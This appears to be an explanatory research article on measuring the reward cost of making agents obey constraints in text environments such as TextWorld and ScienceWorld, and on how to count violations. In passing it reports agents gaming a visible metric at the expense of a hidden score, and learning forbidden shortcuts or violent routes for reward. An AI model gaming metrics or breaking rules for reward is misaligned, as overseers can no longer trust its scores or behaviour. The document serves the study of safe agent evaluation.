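# Does making agents obey constraints cost them reward? Measuring violations and task performance in text environments

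## Text environments, rewards and constraints

A text environment is a simulated world that an agent perceives through written descriptions and changes through written commands. The agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model. For example, it might read that there is a closed fridge in the kitchen, type "open fridge", and read what happens next. Researchers build these environments to train and test agents, and some now use them to study whether agents do a task worse when they have to obey rules.

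Here is a very small game in the style of TextWorld, an environment from Microsoft Research. The task is to eat the apple.

| Command | What the agent reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | You are in a kitchen. You see a table and a closed fridge. | – |
| open fridge | The fridge is open. There is an apple in it. | 0 |
| take apple from fridge | You have the apple. | 0 |
| eat apple | You eat the apple. You have won. | 1 |

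The table shows one episode, meaning one attempt at a task from the starting state until success, failure or the step limit. The rewards the environment gives during this episode add up to a cumulative reward of 1. Experimenters can also run many episodes and report the success rate, the share in which the agent completes the task.

Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that the agent must shut the fridge after taking anything out of it. The agent in the table broke that rule and still earned the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the fridge door. An agent that follows the rule needs one more command and earns the same reward of 1, unless the step limit is three.

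### TextWorld

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents a Python library that generates text games. The user sets the number of rooms and objects and the length of the quest. The generator lays out a map by a random walk, scatters objects over it, and chains actions together so that each makes the next possible. It also ensures the player can win from the starting position. A grammar then turns the result into sentences.

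The engine stores the state of the game as a list of facts, such as at(player, kitchen), closed(fridge) and in(apple, fridge). Every action is a logical rule that requires certain facts, removes some and adds others. Taking the apple requires the player to be in the same room as the fridge and the fridge to be open, and it replaces in(apple, fridge) with in(apple, inventory). The agent sees only the text, so it has to remember what it saw in other rooms. The experimenter can look up the exact state after every command.

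By default, a generated game gives a positive reward only when the player reaches a winning state. The library can also give intermediate rewards. It tracks a sequence of commands that would win from the current position, and gives a positive reward when the last command shortened that sequence, a negative reward when it lengthened it, and zero otherwise. With this option on, shutting the fridge after taking the apple gets zero reward, because the remaining plan is still "eat apple". Shutting it before taking the apple gets a negative reward, because that lengthens the plan. Under the default reward, shutting the fridge gets zero in both cases.

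Step limits also affect task performance. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on TextWorld quests that take four commands to solve. The trained model succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of six commands per episode, 73% with eight, 80% with twelve and 88% with sixteen. They interpret this as saturation beyond eight, though the success rate keeps rising. The experiment involved no rules, but it suggests that a rule that uses up two commands per quest would reduce success much more under a limit of eight than under a limit of sixteen.

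### ScienceWorld and ALFWorld

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is larger and less forgiving of mistakes. It has a fixed map of ten connected places, including a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, and up to 200 kinds of object. In its simple physics simulation, heat flows between objects in contact, a bulb lights when its circuit closes, and a plant dies if nobody waters it. The 30 types of task come from the elementary-school science curriculum and include boiling a substance, testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity, and working out whether a flower colour is a dominant trait. Each type has between 10 and 1,400 variations, which change the key objects, the starting place and the furniture.

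The environment gives partial credit. Each task has a few required goals and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, and meeting any of them raises the score. The score is the cumulative reward, which runs from 0 to 1 in the original paper and from 0 to 100 in most later work. The optional subgoals are meant to nudge agents towards the standard solution, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter. If an added rule forbids the stove, an agent that is halfway through melting the ice by another method when time runs out misses the points for the stove. Part of its measured loss would then come from the scoring scheme, which gives points for using the stove but not for the other method.

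Before working on an object, the agent must usually type "focus on" followed by the object's name, to signal that what follows is intentional. Focusing on the wrong thing can end the episode at once. In a transcript in *Multi²* (2026), a language model told to find a plant reasons that it should focus on a non-living thing, and focuses on a cupboard. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the thermometer task, focusing on the object under test before the thermometer can also end the episode immediately. Some experimenters now warn their agents about this in the prompt, as in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026).

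The 2022 paper describes only scores between 0 and 1, but *PACE* (2026) reports that focusing on the wrong object ends the episode with a score of −100, and *RPMS* (2026) gives the same figure. Counting such an episode as −100 rather than zero can change the average score by more than most effects of steering. If nine of ten episodes score 60 and the tenth ends in a wrong focus, the average is 44 when the tenth counts as −100 and 54 when it counts as zero.

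Published average scores are not all calculated the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that their unguarded agent broke a focusing rule in 70% of episodes, yet its average score was about 44. If all of those episodes had scored −100, the average could not have been higher than −40. Some of the violations may have been harmless, but they note that the agent often stopped within a step or two of a focus error, so it is more likely that the study did not count the penalty in full. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by ignoring partial credit and giving an episode 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

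Other errors let the episode continue but cause changes that the agent cannot undo. *PACE* lists mixing substances, melting a sample and using up the only instance of an object as examples.

Limits on episode length also vary. Wang and colleagues stopped episodes after 100 steps, Gao and colleagues after 40, and *PACE* uses a cap of 150. The simulator's reference solutions for the twelve task types in *PACE* take from 6 to 153 actions, so a cap of 40 would rule out the longest of them even if the agent had no constraints to obey. A command that the parser rejects counts as a step in *PACE* but did not in Wang and colleagues' environment. It is therefore much better to compare agents within one study, under the same limits, than to compare scores from different papers.

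The third common environment is ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020), which puts household tasks, such as heating a potato and placing it on the countertop, into a TextWorld-style simulator.

### How an agent plays

A language-model agent plays in a loop. At each step, a program assembles a prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts one command from the reply and sends it to the environment. The environment returns a new description, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. The ScienceWorld prompt in *State2State* (2026) is typical. It contains the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of action templates such as "open OBJ", for which the model must supply the object. Wang and Ammanabrolu give no such list, so their agents must discover by trial and error which commands the game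 accepts.

Some older agents also wrote their own commands, as the one that Shridhar and colleagues trained for ALFWorld did. Others chose from a list of admissible commands, meaning those that the game would accept in the current state, and they chose by estimated value. The quantity they estimated is the Q-value. For a state s and an action a it is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes a now and then carries on as usual:

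Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ is the reward for the next action, and so on. The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end and γ is 1, the Q-value is the probability that the agent will succeed after taking that action. In the kitchen, "take apple from fridge" has a high Q-value once the fridge is open, and "go to bedroom" has a lower one if few steps remain.

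The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), worked from such a list. It encodes the observation and each candidate command separately and learns how well they fit together. With 1.5 million parameters, it averaged 0.17 across the 30 tasks, while a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on expert demonstrations, averaged 0.08. That ranking dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues have since trained a four-billion-parameter language model that completes 52.9% of its ScienceWorld tasks and 87.5% of its ALFWorld tasks. Completing a task is a stricter test than earning partial credit.

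Q-values remain useful with language models, though they are noisy. In one ALFWorld test, Gao and colleagues had a model propose four commands at every step, tried each distinct one in a copy of the game, and used a second network to estimate the chance of success from the resulting state. Picking the command with the highest estimate gave a success rate of 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four. But when they compared pairs of commands directly, the network ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly, and it was reliable mainly when its two estimates were far apart.

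Q-values also give a rough estimate of how much future reward an agent gives up by obeying a rule at a given moment. The estimate is the Q-value of the best command minus that of the best permitted command. The list of admissible commands also makes the rule easy to enforce, because the experimenter can remove forbidden commands from it. When a model writes free text, there is no list to edit, so the experimenter needs another way to intercept forbidden commands before they reach the environment.

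### Constraint, violation, steering, reward cost

A constraint is a rule about how the agent may do its task, stated separately from the reward. An agent violates a constraint when it executes an action or reaches a state that breaks the rule. A forbidden command that a filter blocks before it runs is not a violation. Steering is any intervention meant to make the agent obey, whether through the prompt, a command filter, training or a change to the model's internal activations.

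The reward cost of steering is then

reward cost = mean reward of the unsteered agent − mean reward of the steered agent, on the same tasks.

If the unsteered agent averages 0.80 and the steered one 0.74, the drop in reward is 0.06. A negative drop means the steered agent did better. Both averages must come from the same tasks, because DRRN averaged 0.56 at finding a non-living thing and 0.03 at boiling, so a slightly different mix of tasks could easily produce a drop unrelated to the constraints.

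Neither TextWorld nor ScienceWorld includes safety constraints. TextWorld's default reward depends only on winning. ScienceWorld penalizes focusing on the wrong object, but that penalty is part of the task's scoring. Wang and colleagues also deliberately made ScienceWorld safer than the real world. For example, an agent that boils something over a campfire cannot burn itself. Researchers studying obedience therefore have to write both the rules and a violation checker, a program that flags each breach in the agent's actions or the states it reached.

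Zhao and colleagues turned rules such as "focus on the thermometer before the object under test" into small programs and ran them over the record of each episode. The environment already punishes the mistake this rule prevents, so an agent has good reason to follow it for the score alone. An agent would not have that reason to follow a rule against using the stove. "Violations in ScienceWorld" can therefore mean unrelated things in two studies, and a small loss of reward under one rule is weak evidence about the loss under another.

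### Why text, and what it leaves out

Text environments are attractive mainly because the experimenter can know exactly what happened. To find out whether an agent left the fridge open, a checker looks for open(fridge) in TextWorld's list of facts, so nobody has to interpret a video. Experiments are also easy to repeat. The experimenter can restart the same game from the same state with and without steering, and a mistake harms no one. Shridhar and colleagues found that training an agent in text was seven times faster than training it in the matching 3D simulator.

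The saving is smaller with large language models, because running the model accounts for most of the expense. Zhao and colleagues' guarded agent used about 85,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per ScienceWorld episode, and their ScienceWorld test set had 60 episodes. With so few episodes, chance alone can move an average by several points.

Text environments remove most of the physical difficulty of acting. An agent can "open the door" without having to grasp a handle, and the description names the objects in view, so the agent never mistakes a mug for a bowl. ALFWorld measures the effect of this by pairing each text game with a three-dimensional version of the same room. In unfamiliar rooms, Shridhar and colleagues' agent completed 35% of tasks in text, but only 10% when it had to recognise objects in images and move through the room step by step. With perfect object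 recognition and the ability to jump directly between places, it completed 26%. A rule such as "never put metal in the microwave" is also easier to obey when the environment names every object.

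## When obeying a constraint must cost reward, and when it need not

If all of the best ways to do a task break a constraint, even a perfect agent has to give up some reward to obey it. Otherwise, a perfect agent can obey the constraint without losing any. Researchers usually make this precise with the constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that seeks reward within a limit on violations.

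### The constrained decision problem

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. The constrained version adds a violation cost c, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. A policy, written π, gives the probability of every action in every situation. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) sets a threshold d on the expected violation cost, and the agent looks for the policy with the most expected reward under that threshold:

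maximise J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

subject to C(π) = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

If γ is 1, C(π) is the average number of violations per episode, and d is the number allowed. Setting d to 0 bans violations altogether. One crowdsourced rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lets an agent with special shoes walk on lava up to five times, so d is 5.

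The limit applies only to the average across episodes. If d is 0.1, an agent can meet it by breaking the rule once in every ten episodes, or by breaking it ten times in one episode out of a hundred. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets a stricter condition. After any possible sequence of events, the expected violation cost from then on must stay within a threshold, so an agent can't make up for an episode with many violations by behaving well in the others.

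*CRPO* (2020) calls the policies that meet the limit feasible. The best feasible policy can never earn more than the best policy overall, because an unconstrained agent is free to follow any feasible policy too:

max J(π) over feasible policies ≤ max J(π) over all policies

The gap between the two sides is the reward lost by obeying the rule. It is zero in the kitchen game, where an agent that shuts the fridge earns the same reward as one that leaves it open. Raising the limit d can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, because it makes more policies feasible.

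The inequality assumes that both agents have the same information and the same commands. Steering can break that assumption. If a prompt tells a ScienceWorld agent to focus on the thermometer first, it gives the agent both a rule and a hint about how to do the task.

### A forbidden shortcut

Suppose that an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A forbidden shortcut takes 4 steps and the permitted route takes 9. The price of the rule depends on how the evaluator scores the episode:

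| Scoring | Shortcut | Permitted route | Price of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, plenty of steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.95 per step | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| No discount, limit of 8 steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row multiplies the reward by 0.95 for every step taken, which gives 0.95⁴ and 0.95⁹. If the first step is not discounted, as in the formulas above, the values are 0.86 and 0.66. The world, the rule and both routes are the same in all three rows, yet one evaluator would report that the agent loses no reward by obeying, and another that it loses all of it.

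Researchers routinely make such choices in published experiments. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the text adventure Zork with a discount of 0.8, then scored them with no discount because the plain sum is easier to interpret. With the training discount, the shortcut above would be worth 0.41 and the permitted route 0.13. An agent would therefore have a strong incentive to learn the forbidden shortcut, though both routes would get the same final score. On two of their quests, they also gave 100 points for success and took off 1 point per step, so obeying our rule would lower the score by 5 points.

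The ScienceWorld studies treated rejected commands differently, and this choice can also affect whether an agent that obeys the constraint reaches the goal. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (2020) does not count rejected commands toward its 100-step limit. Suppose the limit in our example is 10 steps, and an agent on the permitted route types two commands that the parser rejects. The agent reaches the goal if the evaluator ignores those commands, but runs out of steps if they count.

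Allowing a few violations can recover some reward. With the limit of 8 steps and d set to 0.1, the best policy takes the shortcut in one episode out of ten and earns 0.1 on average. This is an instance of a 1999 theorem by Altman. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates the theorem, which says that an optimal constrained policy exists but may have to pick at random among a few fixed policies to meet the constraint's limit exactly.

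### Why an imperfect agent can gain

The inequality is about the best possible policies, and real agents are usually far from those. Write J* for the reward of the best policy overall and J*c for that of the best feasible policy. Let J₀ and J₁ be the mean rewards of the actual agent without and with steering. Then

reward cost = J₀ − J₁ = (J* − J*c) + (J*c − J₁) − (J* − J₀)

The first bracket is how much the rule lowers the best achievable reward, and it is never negative. The second is how far the steered agent falls short of the best obedient agent, and the third is how far the unsteered agent falls short of the best agent overall. If J* is 1.00, J*c is 0.95, J₀ is 0.60 and J₁ is 0.70, the rule lowers the best achievable reward by 0.05, but the measured reward cost is −0.10 because steering reduces the agent's shortfall from 0.40 to 0.25.

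The second bracket can also be negative if the steered agent still breaks the rule. An agent that keeps taking the shortcut under the 8-step limit will earn more than any obedient agent could. A small loss of reward is therefore hard to interpret without the violation rate.

Zahavy and colleagues' Zork experiments are an early example of a restriction that increased reward. Their game had over a thousand possible commands in each state, most of them useless. They trained a network to predict which commands the game would reject, and removed those commands from the agent's list. They define a command as removable only if no optimal policy would choose it, so a perfect restriction would not lower the maximum reward. In a quest to find a troll, the agent had 215 commands, of which 15 were necessary. With elimination, it did much better than the same learner without it, and about as well as a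 learner given a hand-picked list of 35.

Zahavy and colleagues give two reasons why a shorter list of commands helps. A learner that picks the command with the highest estimated Q-value will often pick one whose value it has overestimated, and a shorter list gives it fewer chances to do so. The learner also wastes fewer trials. The size of the benefit again depended on the step limit. In an easier quest with 309 commands, elimination made learning considerably faster when episodes stopped after 100 steps, but the agents with and without elimination both solved the quest well when they had 200.

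An agent loses nothing by giving up useless commands, but rules about behaviour can raise or lower its reward, even within one set of tasks. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes text scenarios in which the agent sees one reward while the experimenter keeps a second, hidden measure of performance. In one scenario, a plugin gives the agent 5 points immediately, then has a 90% chance of corrupting its later actions. Agents that use it typically fail the task and end up with about −3 points, so a rule against the plugin would raise even the visible reward. In another, an action called "close" games a resolution metric, which earns a high visible reward but lowers the hidden score. A rule against that action would lower the visible reward and raise the hidden score.

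Yang and colleagues also found both outcomes. In their grid world, the agent trained to follow written rules earned more reward than one that ignored them. In their robot simulation, when the rules forbade visiting hazards at all, the agent that ignored the rules earned the most reward but committed very many violations. The agents differed in architecture as well as training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the constraint.

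A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, allows a cleaner comparison. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in one grid world, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an adversary trying to catch it, and its reward stayed low. In a second grid world, where slipping into lava loses 1 point, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. The shield in the lava world protected the score as well as enforcing a rule, as does a rule against focusing on the wrong object in ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, Zhao and colleagues' guard raised the average score by about ten points, although two other guarded agents in the same comparison scored seven and ten points below the simplest unguarded one.

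I expect such gains to shrink as agents improve, because a stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for a rule to remove, though the evidence for this is limited. If the unsteered agent is already optimal, full obedience lowers its reward by at least the difference between the best reward achievable without the rule and the best achievable with it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents from fixed datasets, finds that shields help most when data are scarce and the learner is therefore weak. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) added rule-checking programs to tool-using agents and found higher task success on every dataset. On customer-service tasks, however, the gain was not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.18) or for the stronger GPT-5 (p = 1.00).

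### Three small worlds

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built three TextWorld games in which social norms conflict with reward to different degrees.

In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team. It has to collect and put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but neither is part of the task, so the agent can behave well without losing reward.

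In Superhero World, the agent has to learn about a bank robbery and then stop it. It can beat up an informant or do him a favour, and it can shoot the robbers or persuade them to surrender, but the violent path is shorter.

In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns reward for finding and stamping forms. It can also "aid" or "ask" a customer or coworker, but each time it does, a random form loses its reward.

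Four agents played each game, all using advantage actor-critic, a method in which one neural network chooses a command from the admissible list and another estimates how good the choice is. The baseline agent learned from the game's reward alone. The other three also used a classifier, a language model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier takes a description of an action and outputs two scores, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable.

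Two agents used these scores to change the reward. GG-pos multiplied the reward by the "acceptable" score, and GG-mix multiplied it by the difference between the two scores. The third agent, GG-shaped, learned from the ordinary reward but used the classifier to adjust its preferences among commands at each step, a method called policy shaping. Al Nahian and colleagues trained every agent five times in each world. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps in Playground and Superhero World and up to 50 in Clerk World.

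All four agents reached the maximum reward in the first two worlds. In Superhero World, the baseline came to favour the shorter, violent path. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful path, and GG-shaped took it more than half the time. This matches the first row of the shortcut table, because the score was a plain sum and 100 steps left enough time for the longer path. With a discounted score or a tight step limit, the same behaviour could have earned measurably less reward.

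In Clerk World, by contrast, the baseline earned the most. GG-shaped helped people much more often and earned about 40% of the maximum observed score. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, because their formulas multiply the game's reward by a separate score. Helping earns no game reward, so the product is zero however high that score is.

Clerk World has no forbidden actions, so the 60% loss does not measure how much reward an agent gives up by obeying a constraint. The loss partly reflects how much optional help the agent happened to give. A duty to help two customers per episode would be a constraint, and obeying it would reduce reward by the value of the forms lost by helping twice. Helping was also not the only thing that lowered the score, since Al Nahian and colleagues note that the drop in reward later in training did not come from an increase in helpful acts.

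The classifier's errors may account for some of the rest. Crowdworkers wrote three descriptions of each command, and the game picked one at random whenever the agent acted. Averaged over these descriptions, the classifier scored making fun of others 0.32 for acceptable and 0.20 for unacceptable, and going south 0.28 and 0.37. It also scored the other three compass directions as more unacceptable than acceptable. A clerk has to walk around to find forms, so an agent biased against walking could lose reward without helping anybody.

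Wording changed behaviour in Superhero World too. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix separately on each of the three sets of descriptions. With two of the sets it strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the third it learned a mix of peaceful and violent ones because the classifier got some of the labels backwards.

The count of good behaviour is also rough. In Playground World, GG-pos and GG-shaped chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time, but "normative" covers any command that is off the shortest path to completing the task and doesn't cause failure, which would seem to include interrupting a teammate.

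### The rule and its enforcement

In a small TextWorld game, an experimenter can calculate how much a rule lowers the highest achievable reward by searching for the best sequence of commands with and without the rule. Any further loss comes from the agent or from how the experimenter enforces the rule. Such a search is rarely practical in larger environments, but the experimenter can still keep the rules fixed and vary the enforcement to measure how enforcement affects reward.

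*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that act by calling software tools. A program checked each call against a formal version of the company's policy before letting it through. Without the program, five language models completed 72.7% of tasks on average, and at least 33 forbidden calls took effect. With the program, no forbidden calls took effect, but task success fell to 68.9% when it only refused a call (p = 0.007) and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint (p = 0.21).

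Both guarded conditions enforced the same rules, so reward lost to the rules themselves can't explain the two-point difference between them. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it could plausibly arise because agents often repeated a call after a refusal that gave no explanation. One model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions without explanations, and 144 for 104 with them. Across all five models, explanations also raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, from 5.5% to 9.1%.

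Results for single models are much noisier. With explanations, the change in success ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5. The model with the largest loss did better with bare refusals, solving 43 tasks that it failed with explanations. In 35 of those 43, however, none of its calls were refused in the run with explanations, so the explanations can't have caused those failures. Each task ran only once per condition, so random variation is the likely cause.

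Enforcement has much larger effects in other comparisons. On one set of retail tasks, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports task success of 53%, 37% and 10% for the same model under three guards. A badly written check can be even worse. Zhao and colleagues once had a language model write a rule for a simulated online shop from failed episodes alone, and the rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones.

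In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) wrote their own rules for TextWorld's cooking games and for ScienceWorld, and report that their interventions significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance. But if the standard solution to a task already obeys a rule, an agent loses no reward by obeying it. Preserved performance is then evidence only about the enforcement, not about what would happen under a rule that forbids the standard solution.

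Sankar and colleagues tested something close to that on a second benchmark, where their program let agents read records but not change them. Success stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes. Average success across all seven domains fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because tasks in travel, finance and law required the agent to change something. No permitted sequence of calls could complete those tasks, so a clearer explanation of the refusal would not have helped.

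## Counting violations and reward, and reading them together

To measure how much reward agents lose by obeying constraints, an experimenter has to reduce the record of each episode to a number for violations and a number for reward. There are several ways to calculate each number, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Four ways to count violations

Take N episodes. In episode e the agent performs Tₑ actions, of which kₑ break the rule. Let vₑ be 1 if kₑ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Let wₑ be the summed severity of the violations, and let oₑ be the number of opportunities, meaning moments at which the agent had to either follow the rule or break it. With Σ for the sum over all N episodes:

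episode-level violation rate = Σ vₑ / N

per-action violation rate = Σ kₑ / Σ Tₑ

severity-weighted total per episode = Σ wₑ / N

violations per opportunity = Σ kₑ / Σ oₑ

In the kitchen game, the agent had to shut the fridge after taking anything out of it. Every item it takes out is an opportunity, and the number of steps for which the door then stays open could serve as the severity. Here are two invented agents that each play ten episodes of 20 actions:

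| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Violations per action | 8 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Steps with the door left open, per episode | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Violations per item taken out | 8 of 40 | 4 of 5 |

Agent A behaves well in nine episodes and takes food it shouldn't from the fridge in the tenth. Agent B rarely uses the fridge but usually leaves it open when it does. A looks worse than B per action but better on the other three measures.

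The episode-level rate suits rules where a single breach does all the damage, while the total number of violations is better when each breach adds to the harm. The number of violations per opportunity comes closest to measuring how reliably an agent obeys, because an agent can't lower it just by using the fridge less.

Papers sometimes mix up the percentage of episodes with a violation and the average number of violations per episode. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid, described in text, without entering a danger zone. They define the violation rate as the percentage of episodes in which the agent enters a danger zone, but report values as high as 2.588. They explain that an episode can contain several violations, so the figures must be average counts per episode.

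An episode-level rate also counts a slight breach the same as a serious one. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) sets a limit on the force at a robot's wrist. It reports both the share of episodes that exceed the limit and the excess force multiplied by how long it lasts.

Severity is harder to put on a scale when violations differ in kind. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled harmful actions in 25 text adventure games with a degree from 1 to 3, where theft is 2 and murder is 3. Their Immorality metric adds up the degrees over an episode. The degrees only rank the harms, but adding them treats them as amounts, so two thefts count as worse than one murder. The weighting can change which agent looks better. One of their steered agents had a higher Immorality score than another overall (2.44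 against 1.90), but a lower one when they counted only degree-3 actions (0.040 against 0.054).

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to a per-opportunity rate. It gives web-browsing agents 375 office tasks and 3,057 policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record. For each type of policy, its Risk Ratio is the number of violations divided by the number of policies. But a policy counts even if the agent never reaches the page where it applies, so an agent that gets stuck early can have a low Risk Ratio. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents rarely violated the policies about off-limits areas because those policies come up late in long tasks.

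### Attempted and executed violations

When a guard blocks a forbidden command, the agent has attempted a violation without executing it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts only executed violations. Hendrycks and colleagues also count failed attempts but score them one degree lower, so an attempted theft gets 1 instead of 2.

Executed violations measure what happened, but attempted violations are better evidence of what the agent would do if the guard failed. When Zhao and colleagues' guard blocks an action, it tells the agent which rule the action would have broken and gives it two more tries. The agent complied within those tries after 35% of blocks in ScienceWorld (60 of 171) and 88% in a simulated online shop (52 of 59). Counting only executed violations would miss this difference, because they occurred in 0% of episodes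 in ScienceWorld and 1% in the shop.

A blocked action can still take effect. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks each action of a customer-service agent and can send it back for revision. After three attempts in one turn, the agent's last proposal takes effect even if the checker rejects it. Sah and colleagues count that action as a violation if it breaks the policy, but an evaluator who counted only blocks would miss it. The paper also reports its highest interception rate, 94%, as a share of non-compliant actions in one place and as a share of episodes in another. A checker that caught one forbidden action in every episode but missed nine others would do badly on the first measure and very well on the second.

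### Programs and models as checkers

Levy and colleagues detect violations with programs. One looks for forbidden page addresses, and another compares the agent's request for consent with the required wording, allowing for small differences. Such programs give the same result whenever they check the same behavior, but they only handle cases their author foresaw, so an agent that asks for consent in unexpected words could fail the check.

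*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of 5,558 images and instructions about hazards such as a cat in a microwave, uses GPT-4 as the judge instead, arguing that natural-language instructions vary too much for fixed rules. A model judge can apply a rule as vague as "do no harm", but it makes mistakes, possibly at different rates for steered and unsteered agents. If it is lenient towards agents that mention safety, steering will appear to work better than it does.

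Sah and colleagues combine the two methods. A script labels every episode, and a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, cross-checks the labels. However, GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the two models they tested, so it may miss the kinds of error it tends to make.

Zhao and colleagues audited their episodes with the same automatically written rules that had guarded the agent. This makes their result partly circular, because the audit can't find violations that the rules miss. In a replay of ScienceWorld episodes, these rules blocked nothing that a hand-written set would have allowed, but they missed 19% of the actions that the hand-written set would have blocked. An audit with the hand-written rules might therefore have found some violations in the guarded episodes.

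### Episode length and the scope of the checker

Focusing on the wrong object can end a ScienceWorld episode, which distorts any per-action rate. In one audit, Zhao and colleagues' unguarded agent took 220 actions in 20 episodes, while the guarded agent took 625.

Suppose each agent had made one focus error in 14 of 20 episodes. The per-action rate would be 6.4% for the unguarded agent and 2.2% for the guarded one, so the guard would seem to have prevented about two thirds of the violations when it had prevented none. The rates would differ because the guarded agent survives longer and adds more harmless actions to the denominator. A plain count of violations has the opposite bias, since an agent that survives longer has more time to break other rules.

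Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on the episode-level rate for ScienceWorld. In the online shop, episodes last at most 15 steps and the agents took similar numbers of actions (579 to 744), so both rates led to the same conclusion.

The episode-level rate also depends on episode length. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking a rule at every step will break it in 20% of episodes that last 11 steps and 47% of those that last 31. A guard that prevents one fatal error could lengthen episodes and so make the agent look less obedient to every other rule. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting episode lengths and counting violations up to the same step for both agents.

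The same audit also counted violations of a rule that was not under test. Zhao and colleagues' full checker included a rule, the same for both agents, against repeating an action that had no effect. The checker reported 78 violations by the guarded agent, all for repeatedly looking around. The guarded agent had no violations of the focus rules, which were under test. The repetition rule also accounted for 85 of the 98 actions that both guards blocked in their comparison of automatic and hand-written guards.

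They recommend checking only the rules that differ between the two conditions. That is the right way to judge whether a guard enforces its own rule, but it can hide side effects. An agent might look around repeatedly because the guard keeps refusing its other actions, in which case the guard would have caused the 78 repetitions. Listing violations separately for each family of rules, for both agents, would show whether the guard enforces its own rule without hiding its side effects.

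Adding rules also raises the episode-level violation rate. An agent that obeys each rule in 95% of episodes, independently of the others, breaks no rules in 95% of episodes with one rule, but in only 60% of episodes with ten. Levy and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. Violation rates from studies with different numbers of rules are therefore not comparable.

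### Counting reward

Cumulative reward is the most direct measure of performance, but 10 points may be a lot in one game and very little in another. Hendrycks and colleagues normalise it. Their Percent Completion is

100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

Some episodes start partway through a game, so the formula counts only the points still available. An agent that starts with 40 of 100 points and finishes with 55 has completed 25%. The percentage can be negative because some games take points away.

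A success rate is easier to interpret than an average score, but it ignores partial progress. When Zhao and colleagues compared two unguarded agents in ScienceWorld, each completed 3 of 60 tasks, but one averaged 27.5 points and the other 31.9. If an agent hardly ever succeeds, steering can greatly lower its score before its success rate changes.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts must succeed. Levy and colleagues count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, which favours erratic agents. Their best agent completed 20% of tasks without a violation by that standard, and 5% when all three attempts had to succeed and comply.

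The reward lost to constraints should be calculated from task performance alone, without the penalty for violations. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports a score that adds the task cost and the safety penalty together. It also reports a violation rate, but a steered agent can improve the combined score by breaking fewer rules even if it does the task worse.

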